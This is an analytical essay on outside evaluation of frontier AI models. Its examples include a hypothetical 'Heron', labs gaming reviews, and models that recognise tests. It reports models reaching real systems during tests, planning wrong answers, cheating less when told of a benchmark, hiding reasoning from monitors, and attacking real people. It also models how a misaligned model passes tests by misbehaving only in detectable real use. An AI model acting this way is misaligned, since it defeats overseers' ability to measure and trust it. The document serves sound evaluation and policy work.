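Testing can also harm uninvolved people. In mid-2026 several developers and evaluators discovered that models under test had reached external computer systems. In Anthropic's case, testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular, had left the connection open, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026).

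Anthropic found three such cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test records. It found no evidence of lasting harm, but two of the three affected organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them. In September it revealed a fourth case (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*).

Developers then tightened the conditions for testing. Anthropic suspended all hacking tests that might reach the public internet. OpenAI paused some training and testing after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the company also restricted internet access and now monitors every internal use of a model with tools. These rules apply to testing in general, but an outside evaluator working on a developer's systems would also have to follow them.

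Isolation makes a hacking test safer but less realistic, because real attackers use the internet. Monitoring conflicts with the evaluator's need for secrecy, because a log of what Heron did may also reveal the test questions. The developer could let a separate security team read the logs and forbid it to share them with the staff who train the model. Before each test, one named person should check that the internet connection is closed, because at Anthropic each side could have assumed that the other had checked.

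The same incidents support giving evaluators earlier access. Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it happened much earlier in development. But early versions may have weaker safeguards, so evaluators who test them need the stronger containment that developers have introduced.

### Why access alone is not enough

Even if Heron's developer opened every file and answered every question, the evaluators might still be unable to tell whether Heron was safe. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raised this problem less than two weeks after Anthropic and OpenAI made their embedding pledges. What an evaluator finds is evidence of safety only if a dangerous model would probably have produced a different result.

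Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing" when the risk is losing control of AI. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or only taught them to do well on those tests. Companies also rarely make structured claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute.

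METR's experience at Anthropic supports this. Much of the non-public evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Publishing all of it would have let more people join the debate but might not have settled it.

Developers can make access more useful by stating claims that an evaluator can test. For example, a developer could claim that Heron completes fewer than 5% of a named set of hacking tasks when run without its safeguards and with 50 million tokens per attempt. An evaluator could check this with the right version of the model and enough computing power, whereas "Heron poses a low risk" is too vague to check. To check a claim that the developer's monitoring would catch 95% of Heron's attempts to copy its own weights, the evaluator would need access to the monitoring system and the people who run it.

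## How companies can game or avoid a review

A claim that is precise enough to check also gives the developer a target. If Heron has to complete fewer than 5% of a named set of hacking tasks, the developer can make the model safer or find another way to get the right number. It has four main ways to do so:

- **Tuning to the test:** it trains Heron to refuse those particular tasks and leaves similar ones alone.
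- **Selective reporting:** it runs the test 20 times and submits the lowest score.
- **Staying outside the trigger:** it changes how it trains, labels or uses Heron so that no review is due.
- **Not looking:** it never runs the test, because it would have to disclose a bad result.

Some of this is fraud, but much of it is legal, and some happens without anyone intending it.

### The best of several scores

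Test scores vary from run to run, even for the same model. Suppose a model called Heron must score below 50 to pass a test of dangerous ability. Its true average is 55, with a standard deviation of 5, so about two-thirds of its scores fall between 50 and 60. A single run then has a 16% chance of passing. The chance that ten independent runs all fail is 0.84^10, or about 18%, so a developer that runs the test ten times has about an 82% chance of at least one pass.

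| Runs | Lowest score, on average | Chance of at least one pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 16% |
| 5 | 49.2 | 58% |
| 10 | 47.3 | 82% |
| 20 | 45.7 | 97% |

Reporting all 20 runs would expose Heron, because their average would usually fall within about two points of 55. Staff can also mislead reviewers without planning to, by rerunning a test because the first result looked odd and stopping once a result looks right.

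Choosing among different versions of a model is harder to judge, because the version with the best score may actually be better. If the true differences between versions are as large as the noise in their scores, about half of the winner's lead over the average version is real and half is luck. A fresh test of the chosen version removes the luck, as long as the developer can't use the result to choose again.

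### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case in AI involves Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests and found that some companies tested many versions privately and published only their preferred version's score. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 over three months.

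In a simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary box in the same paper inconsistently gives about 100 points for 10 versions. The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one model to the real site. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine models ranked between them.

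LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the size of the simulated gain depends on how much variation the researchers assumed. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. It added that any company may test privately, and that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped.

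LMArena is right about the simulation, and new votes do cancel out luck. But the overlapping margins of error don't answer the criticism, because a company that picks the best of several scores is exploiting that error. Even 11 points could matter in a ranking where four models are within 17 points of each other. The programmer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first replies skipped the main issue, that companies could hide their worse scores. The critics had an interest too, as eight of the paper's thirteen authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

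Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. LMArena (2025) adopted a milder policy in May of that year. If a company tests more than 10 versions at once, the released model's score stays "provisional" until it has collected 2,000 new votes. LMArena also agreed to list retired models and share its voting data, but it still gives the scores of unreleased versions only to the company testing them.

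A company can avoid the provisional label by testing exactly 10 versions. If luck were the only difference between versions, picking the best of 10 would still inflate the score about three-quarters as much as picking the best of 27. A safety review is more exposed to this problem than a leaderboard, because new votes can correct a leaderboard score after release, while a safety score stays the same unless somebody tests the model again.

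### Learning the test

A developer can also raise a score by training on material that resembles the test. Singh and colleagues trained several copies of a model on the same amount of data, but varied the share that came from Chatbot Arena. As that share rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a set of similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while performance on other tasks improved little.

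LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions marked by an AI model, so the result is weak evidence about a live site with human voters. That is a fair defence of the site, but many safety tests are also fixed sets of questions. Even on the live site, 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 reappeared word for word the next month.

Secret questions are not a complete solution, because a developer can learn about a test from its scores alone. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrated this for machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit answers and see their score but not the correct answers. Their simulated cheat worked as follows:

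1. Submit many random lists of answers to a set of yes-or-no questions.
2. Keep the lists that score better than half marks.
3. For each question, choose the answer that most of the remaining lists give.

The combined list does well on the questions used for scoring but no better than a coin toss on any others. The false gain grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so quadrupling the submissions roughly doubles it.

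Blum and Hardt proposed announcing a new score only if it clearly beats the entrant's previous best. This hides small lucky gains, so the cheat mostly fails. When they applied the method to 1,785 entries from a real competition, the ranking barely changed, because those entrants had not overfitted much. Withholding results would do more harm in a safety review. If evaluators tell Heron's developer only whether the model passed, the developer learns less about how to game the test but also less about what to repair. Evaluators could share detailed results from one set of questions and keep another set for the final decision.

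### Volkswagen and the European emissions gap

Volkswagen and its sister brands sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that recognised an emissions test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars turned their pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to health. According to the official notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software recognised a test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had run and the air pressure. An AI model that recognises a test might also behave better during it, even if nobody programmed it to.

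The affected cars dated back to the 2009 model year, but the EPA did not accuse Volkswagen until September 2015. Regulators had found the software after an independent analysis, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. Volkswagen later agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, about $7,300 per car, on top of multi-billion-dollar settlements. A penalty of that size should deter cheating, but it did not help people who had already breathed the fumes for years.

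A week after the accusation, EPA (2015) wrote to all carmakers that it might now test any vehicle under conditions found in normal driving, to look for such software. It did not disclose the details of the new tests. The extra testing would be harder to recognise, but EPA warned manufacturers that it might also take more time.

In Europe, official emissions figures for cars became less accurate even without such software. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) compares cars' official carbon dioxide emissions with their emissions on the road. Based on drivers' fuel records, the average gap was 4% for cars registered in 2001 and about 37% for those registered in 2016. A steady rise under one test procedure is consistent with manufacturers learning the test, though changes in driving could also have contributed.

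The EU began introducing a more realistic laboratory test in 2017. For cars registered between 2021 and 2023, the gap in drivers' records was only 11–12%, but it was growing again. Plug-in hybrids emitted on average about five times their official figure in 2023, mainly because the test assumed their owners would drive on electricity much more than they did.

The EU's Joint Research Centre had pointed out that a laboratory test can close only part of the gap, so regulators also began monitoring cars on the road. According to the European Commission, new cars must carry a meter that records fuel consumption, and national authorities must test cars already in use to check their official figures. Data from the meters showed a gap of 18–19% for cars other than plug-in hybrids, larger than the drivers' records had shown. But carmakers' legal targets still depend on the official figures. Those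 figures fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, while estimated real emissions fell by 15%.

The equivalent for Heron would be to compare how often it gives harmful answers in real use and in the pre-release test. A growing difference would be a reason to change the test. However, such monitoring would affect customers' privacy and wouldn't help with published weights that people run on their own computers.

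### The untested side of the car

Tuning to a test can be legal, and testers may even encourage it. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American nonprofit that rates cars, introduced a crash test in which a quarter of the car's front hits a barrier at 40 mph. The IIHS tested only the driver's side, because cars don't always carry a passenger. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating.

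IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs that all had good driver-side ratings. One performed at a good level, three were acceptable, two were marginal and one was poor. The poor one was a Toyota RAV4, whose door opened and whose structure was pushed in by up to 13 inches more than on the driver's side.

Two of the seven SUVs had visibly different structures on the two sides. Two others looked symmetrical but held up much worse on the passenger's side, so inspecting the design would not have revealed the problem. IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to strengthen the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly, and hoped they would do the other side later.

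The engineers also ran an older crash test on the passenger's side of two of the SUVs, including the RAV4, and both did well. IIHS thought this was because countries that drive on the left use the older test on that side, so a manufacturer selling worldwide has to strengthen both sides. This supports the idea that manufacturers respond to what is tested, though two cars are not much evidence.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) added a passenger-side crash test in 2017. *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (The Truth About Cars, 2017) reported that none of the midsize cars in the first official round had a poor or marginal structure. FenderBender (2018) reported that five of seven small SUVs earned good ratings the next April, and that a car now needed at least an acceptable rating on the test to win the institute's top award. The later tests covered different groups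 of vehicles, so they don't measure how much any one model improved.

Heron's developer might likewise strengthen its refusals in English because the evaluators write in English. An evaluator could test for this by translating a random tenth of the questions into other languages. If Heron refuses 99% of the English requests but only 70% of the translated ones, its English score is a poor measure of its overall safety.

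### Staying outside the trigger

A developer can avoid a review by keeping its model below the threshold that triggers one. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) note in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that laws and bills have defined the models they cover by the number of computing operations, the money invested or the size of the model. Each of these is easy to count, so a developer can easily stay below a limit on it. If Heron's planned training would use 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations, the developer can cut the plan by 6% and escape a threshold of 10²⁶. It can then make up for the cut by letting Heron compute for longer when it answers.

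A threshold based on ability tracks the danger more closely, but someone has to test the model to apply it. If the developer runs the tests and doesn't try hard enough to draw out Heron's abilities, Heron can stay below the threshold. Executive Order 14409 has the government decide whether a model crosses the threshold, but only for developers that volunteer.

A law could use both kinds of threshold and review any model that crosses either. An outside body could also give every new model from a large developer a short screening test. At 30 releases a year and two days per test, this would take a team 60 days a year. Because a short test understates ability, the body would have to set a low cut-off, which would send more harmless models to a full review.

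An AI authority could look for training runs that end just below a threshold, as the suspicious pollution readings in Gujarat did. But there are so few developers that it would rarely have enough cases to tell avoidance from coincidence.

A company can avoid a review by splitting a large change into minor updates. Suppose a rule requires a new review when an update raises a model's score on a hacking test by more than 10 points. The company then releases an update every two months, each adding 4 points, and the model gains 24 points in a year without a review. If the rule instead compares each update with the last version an evaluator reviewed, the third update triggers a review. The comparison should cover the model's tools and filters as well as its weights.

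A developer can also avoid a review tied to public release by never releasing the model. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. Their reported motive was caution, not avoiding review, and a reviewer would often want a dangerous model withheld.

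A company can avoid a pre-release review by keeping a model internal, and still profit by using it to write code and speed up research. A stricter review makes this more attractive. But as Anthropic itself said, keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. California's SB 53 requires only summaries of the risks from internal use. A stronger rule could require a review before, for example, more than 100 employees use a model or before it can change the company's own code. Evaluators would then have to review some models that never reach the public, and see more of the company's secrets.

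### How a weak rule can reduce safety

In theory, drawing the line in the wrong place can be worse than having no rule. Laufer and colleagues model two companies. A developer builds a general-purpose model and makes it safe to some level. A specialist, such as a company that turns the model into a medical assistant, can then make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. Each company spends the amount on safety that maximises its own profit, and each further improvement costs more than the last.

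In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, *s*. If the developer contributes *g*, it pays *g*², and the specialist pays (*s* − *g*)² for the rest. With an equal split of the revenue, their profits are:

- developer: *s*/2 − *g*²
- specialist: *s*/2 − (*s* − *g*)²

Without regulation, the developer and the specialist each contribute 0.25 to the product's safety level, which reaches 0.50. Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist to sell a product with a safety level of at least 0.49, just below the current level. The developer can now contribute nothing, knowing that the specialist must bring the product up to 0.49 by itself. The developer's profit rises, the specialist's almost disappears, and safety falls to 0.49.

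The same formulas give larger losses for weaker rules. They also show what happens when the regulator sets a minimum for both companies:

| Rule | Developer contributes | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
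| Developer must reach 0.50 and specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

When the minimum applies to both companies, safety doubles and both earn more. Neither would have done the extra work alone, because each pays the full cost of its own work but receives only half of the extra revenue. The rule lets each rely on the other to do its part. In the full model, the companies bargain over how to split the revenue, but a minimum of 0.49 for the specialist alone still reduces safety from 0.50 to 0.49.

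Laufer and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions about how costs rise, some weak rule of this kind backfires whenever the two companies share the revenue. They also assume that a regulator can measure safety accurately, that customers reward it, and that a specialist can make up for the developer's neglect. These assumptions fit a medical assistant's everyday mistakes better than a model's ability to help design a pathogen. Customers may pay nothing extra to prevent a catastrophe, and a specialist may be unable to remove a dangerous ability from a model it only rents.

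*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds no such backfiring in a different model, where several specialists compete and more safety training reduces accidents at a diminishing rate. Minimum standards for either the developer or the specialists increase that side's spending on safety, though very strict ones might drive the developer out of the market. The model leaves out catastrophic risks. Backfiring is therefore possible but depends on the market. Both models still suggest that regulating only the companies that use a frontier model is risky. In Tsoy's model, the original developer may also spend too little on safety if it is unregulated.

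### Reasons not to look

A duty to disclose dangers gives a developer a reason not to look for them. Suppose a test of Heron's biological knowledge costs $2 million and has a 20% chance of revealing a serious danger. If it does, the developer must report the danger and delay the release, which costs $100 million. Running the test therefore costs the developer $22 million on average.

If the developer doesn't look, there is still a 20% chance that the danger exists. If it does exist, say there is a 10% chance that it causes harm that costs the developer $500 million. The expected cost of not looking is then $10 million, so the developer saves $12 million by not looking.

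It is hard to know how often developers avoid tests, because a test that nobody ran leaves no record. Developers also rarely have to refuse a test outright, since they can give the biology team a small budget, schedule its work for after the release, or ask only questions that earlier models answered safely.

### Remedies and their costs

Each behaviour calls for a different remedy:

| Behaviour | Remedy | Main cost |
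|---|---|---|
| Tuning to the test | Secret questions that change regularly | Experts must keep writing new ones, and developers can't check them for errors |
| Selective reporting | A record of every run | More results to review, and a reason to run fewer tests |
| Staying outside the trigger | Several triggers, and random checks after release | Reviews of harmless models |
| Not looking | Compulsory minimum tests, and protection for prompt disclosure | Some careless developers escape punishment |

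A secret test is less fair to developers, because a faulty question could hold back a safe model. The evaluator can reduce this problem by publishing the topics and marking rules in advance, and the old questions once it has replaced them. It may have to show questions about weapons only to reviewers with security clearances.

To prevent selective reporting, the developer would have to register each formal test before starting it, as drug companies do with clinical trials. It could still run the test informally first and register it only when it expected to pass. An embedded evaluator could look for these unregistered runs in the company's computing records. Developers run many tests while building a model, and some fail because of software errors, so outsiders would need explanations of the results as well as the scores.

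Random checks work only if the company can't predict them. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated a company that reports a figure to an auditor 12 times. They gave it five tricks:

- reporting old figures
- adding a fixed amount to the truth
- choosing the best of five estimates
- using a smaller sample when results are bad
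- lying only when no audit is due

They set these against five ways of auditing: a single audit, audits at regular intervals, audits at random times, audits with a minimum sample size, and extra audits after a suspicious result.

In the simulations, one way a company can escape detection is to lie only when it knows nobody is checking. If the auditor announces which four of the 12 reports it will check, the company can safely falsify the other eight. Extra audits after a suspicious result don't help, because the four reports the auditor checks are all honest. If the auditor secretly picks four at random instead, the chance that it misses all eight false reports is 1 in 495. A company that falsifies only one report still escapes two times out of three, so random checks are better at stopping habitual cheating than a single lie.

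The other way to escape detection is to supply weak evidence, such as results from a small sample. Suppose the true figure is 35% and the company reports 40%. With a sample of 1,000, the auditor's rule allows for an error of about 3 points, so the auditor catches the lie. With a sample of 100, the rule allows for nearly 10 points, so the lie passes. Requiring a sample of at least 500 prevents this but makes each report more expensive.

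Burnat and Davidson invented the company behaviour in their benchmark and did not model the companies' profits. The benchmark therefore helps identify which check stops which trick, but it doesn't measure how often real companies cheat. It also covers monitoring after release, when an authority can check a model again. If the model's weights have been published, however, a random check might find a danger when nobody can withdraw the model.

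The remedies can also undermine one another. If a developer must report every run, each additional test of Heron could produce another bad result to report, which gives the developer more reason not to test. A reporting duty therefore needs to be paired with a compulsory minimum of testing. In the example above, a guaranteed penalty of more than $12 million for skipping the biology test would make testing the cheaper choice.

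Protecting developers that honestly disclose dangers can achieve the same result without a penalty. The cost of a bad finding might fall from $100 million to $30 million if a developer that promptly reports a danger pays no fine and may release Heron with the dangerous function switched off. Looking for the danger would then cost $8 million on average, less than the $10 million for not looking. Aviation has similar protections for pilots and mechanics who report their mistakes.

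A developer that reports a problem should be protected from fines for what it reports, but not from having to compensate victims, and it should lose the protection if it hid the problem or failed to fix it. The protection also needs a reporting deadline, such as 72 hours after staff first see the result. Otherwise a developer could withhold a bad finding until a journalist or an evaluator was about to reveal it.

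## Models that recognise a test

A developer that promptly reports every result can still mislead people if its model behaves differently during tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. If a model is careful whenever it recognises a test and careless in ordinary use, an honest evaluator working with an honest company will write a reassuring but wrong report. Replacing the evaluator with a government agency doesn't help, because the agency sees the same good behaviour.

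Volkswagen had to program its cars to detect a test, but a model can come to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with simulated organisms that evolved. The researchers wanted to avoid organisms that multiplied quickly, so they checked the rate at particular times. The organisms evolved to multiply slowly during the checks and quickly the rest of the time. They did not plan this, but it emerged because those that passed the checks survived.

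### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

A model may be able to tell a test from real use without writing that it suspects one, and it may write that it suspects a test without changing its behaviour. In an early example that Kovařík and colleagues reproduce, Claude 3.7, a 2025 model, recognised a test, wrote that it suspected one and changed its behaviour. It had read that a high score in biology would prevent its release, and it wrote that it would give some wrong answers. It then wrote that this looked like a test of its ethics, and gave the right answers instead.

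OpenAI separately measured how well an older model, GPT-5.2, could recognise tests and how often it said it was in one. To measure recognition, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026) showed complete transcripts to fresh copies of the model and asked whether each came from a test. The copies said yes for at least 98.9% of transcripts from every kind of ordinary test and for 5.4% of real conversations. Obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, largely explained their answers. When GPT-5.2 took the tests, it wrote that it was in an alignment evaluation in about 1% of runs in one group of behaviour tests and 27% in another. The model could therefore recognise tests far more often than it mentioned them.

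### The rates for Claude Mythos 5.2

Newer models more often raise the possibility that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned that several properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The model may have considered the possibility without believing it, and a single test can't show how often it does so in other settings.

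Anthropic used a different measure. It reviewed transcripts of simulated situations with tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures from the Mythos 5.2 system card.

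The 43% figure is more worrying than the 96% figure because it concerns what the model did as well as what it considered. But cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much awareness of the test changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, readers can't correct the other safety results for this effect.

### Why silence proves little

Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, internal readings suggested the model suspected it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts without writing this down. Internal readings can also miss such suspicions, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

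Models can also do more thinking without writing it down. AISI found that, without written working, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, 凤凰网科技 reports. The previous best model could only solve problems that would take about 6 minutes. Guessing that an office full of invented employees is a test takes much less thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

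Evaluators sometimes see only part of a model's reasoning. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models as controllers of a simulated robot and found no sign that Claude Fable 5.2 suspected a test. But Alt could read only summaries of that model's reasoning, and the two GPT models rarely returned any. Most of the suspicion came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose full reasoning was visible. Differences in stated suspicion between companies' models may therefore mostly reflect how much reasoning each company discloses.

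### Evidence that models act differently

The clearest way to measure how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour is to run the same task with and without telling the model that it is a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with a task that offered a tempting way to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

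On a wider set of such tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5. But peralice thought the two models were about equally bad in other ways, such as overstating their results and exploiting weak marking. A buyer who saw only the scores would think Fable 5.2 much more honest. The work took a few days and peralice calls it very tentative, and the added line is far more obvious than the clues in most tests. It is still good evidence that a model's knowledge of a test can change its score a great deal.

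The robot study is weaker evidence because nobody deliberately varied the model's suspicion. Its tasks paired a harmless-sounding instruction with a hidden danger, such as clearing away a knife when the only free space was a child's toy box. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. More obvious dangers may have made the model both more suspicious and more cautious. In one run, the model suspected a test, guessed that the evaluator wanted the dangerous action, and carried it out.

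If suspicion did cause the whole difference, the error in a test's result would depend on how often the model became suspicious. Suppose a model is unsafe in 39% of real uses. The unsafe rate measured in a test would be 36%, close to the true rate, if the model recognised the test in 19% of runs, but about 25% if it recognised the test in 96% of runs.

Even experts with good access can disagree about why a model's behaviour has improved. After Mythos 5 attacked real people during an AISI hacking test in July, Anthropic and AISI agreed that it was the most aggressive model they had tested. But they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because those models recognised the evaluation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

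A model can also mistake real life for a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's July test in simulation. As in the original incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning treats the situation as a simulation. A developer should therefore not be able to dismiss a bad result by saying that Heron knew nobody would get hurt.

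### Effort that depends on the framing

A model may also deliberately perform below its ability. AISI reported in December 2025 that models could do this when prompted to, but it had no evidence that they did so spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026).

A sentence about a test's consequences may be enough to prompt a model to plan wrong answers. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, Claude 3.7 did this after reading what a high score would lead to, though it then dropped the plan.

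Suppose an evaluator tells Heron that the tasks test for dangerous hacking skills, and Heron completes 20 of 100. When the evaluator describes the same tasks as routine security work, Heron completes 35. The first score understated Heron's ability, whether it held back because it recognised a test or because of the stated purpose. Evaluators should repeat some tasks with an ordinary description and compare the scores.

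### The evaluation game

Kovařík and colleagues use a game to work out how much evidence a passed test provides. An evaluator gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests. If the assistant deliberately writes insecure code in any of them, the developer withholds it. Otherwise, customers use it 10,000 times. Before testing, the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, which here means that it behaves as if it wanted to write insecure code for customers. A well-behaved assistant always passes. A misaligned one gains one point for each insecure program that reaches a customer, and nothing if the developer withholds the assistant.

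If the model can't tell tests from real use, it has to misbehave at the same rate, *p*, in both. Its expected gain is the chance of passing every test multiplied by the number of insecure programs it would then write:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000*p*

This is greatest when *p* is 1 in 1,001. The misaligned model then has a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes, it writes about 10 insecure programs. Because well-behaved models always pass, a pass lowers the evaluator's estimate of the probability that the model is misaligned only from 50% to 27%.

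With 10,000 tests, the misaligned model would still pass 37% of the time, because its best strategy would be to misbehave less often. But it would then write only about one insecure program. Tests that a model can't recognise therefore limit the harm it does, even when it passes them.

The same game has much worse results when something gives real use away:

| When the misaligned model can tell | Chance of passing | Suspicion after a pass | Insecure programs in 10,000 uses |
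|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| In 5% of real uses, but never in tests | 100% | 50% | 500 |
| Always | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |

In the middle row, the model does best by behaving well until it is certain that it is in real use, so the evaluator learns nothing from a pass, and further tests don't help. A small difference between testing and use can thus make a large set of tests uninformative.

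The result is better if the clues appear in the tests instead. When most tests are obvious and real use contains no clues, a misaligned model will treat the absence of clues as a sign of real use and misbehave, so a realistic test can catch it. For Heron, adding 50 convincing tests might help more than adding 5,000 obvious ones.

The numbers are not forecasts, because nobody knows the chance that Heron is misaligned, and a real evaluator would overlook some insecure code or mistake it for an honest error. The game also has little bearing on evidence that a model can do something, since a success proves the ability even if Heron recognised the test. Evaluation awareness undermines evidence that a model behaves well or lacks an ability.

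### Replaying real conversations

Evaluators can make tests realistic by taking them from real use. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI started with conversations between users and an existing model, with identifying details removed. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had a new model write the next reply. They counted the bad replies to predict how often the new model would misbehave after release, a prediction they could later check. The study, published in July 2026, used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5-series models.

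The replayed conversations looked much more like real use than ordinary tests did. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned possible monitoring or grading 0.12% of the time in real conversations, compared with 62–76% in tests of misbehaviour. In replayed conversations, this rate and the two other measures of awareness were within 2.6 times the rates in real use.

The predictions were useful but uneven. When a kind of banned content, such as sexual material, became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the replays predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, against 54% for the difficult prompts that OpenAI normally uses. But for GPT-5.4, the replays did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. They also underestimated how often it would use the browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and the true figure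 was 35.2, a gap that arose mainly because the test set-up didn't match the real one.

Agents are harder to simulate, because they change files and contact other systems. The researchers had another model imitate the responses of those systems in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. At first, a model shown a real session and a simulated one correctly picked the real one 88% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original session, the code and other records, the model comparing the sessions was right about half the time, no better than guessing.

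Replays are least useful for rare disasters. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a million replays have only about a 10% chance of including it. Old conversations may also never require a new ability. Developers have the best data, although outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. The GPT-5 series is also old by now, and a newer model might notice differences that those models missed.

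### Rules for a model that may know

An evaluator can begin by measuring how realistic the review's tests are. They could mix test transcripts with real ones, have a copy of Heron sort them, and report the result. If Heron picks out 99% of the tests, its good behaviour in them should count for little. The evaluator could also run important tests in pairs, with and without an obvious clue that the scenario is a test, to estimate how much recognising a test changes Heron's score.

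Access to a model's reasoning and internal activity helps evaluators detect when it suspects a test but doesn't say so in its answers. But a regulator shouldn't set a maximum rate of stated suspicion, because that would reward developers for training models not to state it. Kovařík and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI penalised a model for deceptive reasoning, and the model learned to hide the reasoning while continuing the bad behaviour. A low rate of stated suspicion is reassuring only if internal readings and paired tests also indicate little suspicion.

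Checks also have to continue after release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour review before its staff could use it widely as an agent, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that staged release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation should matter more than tests before release.

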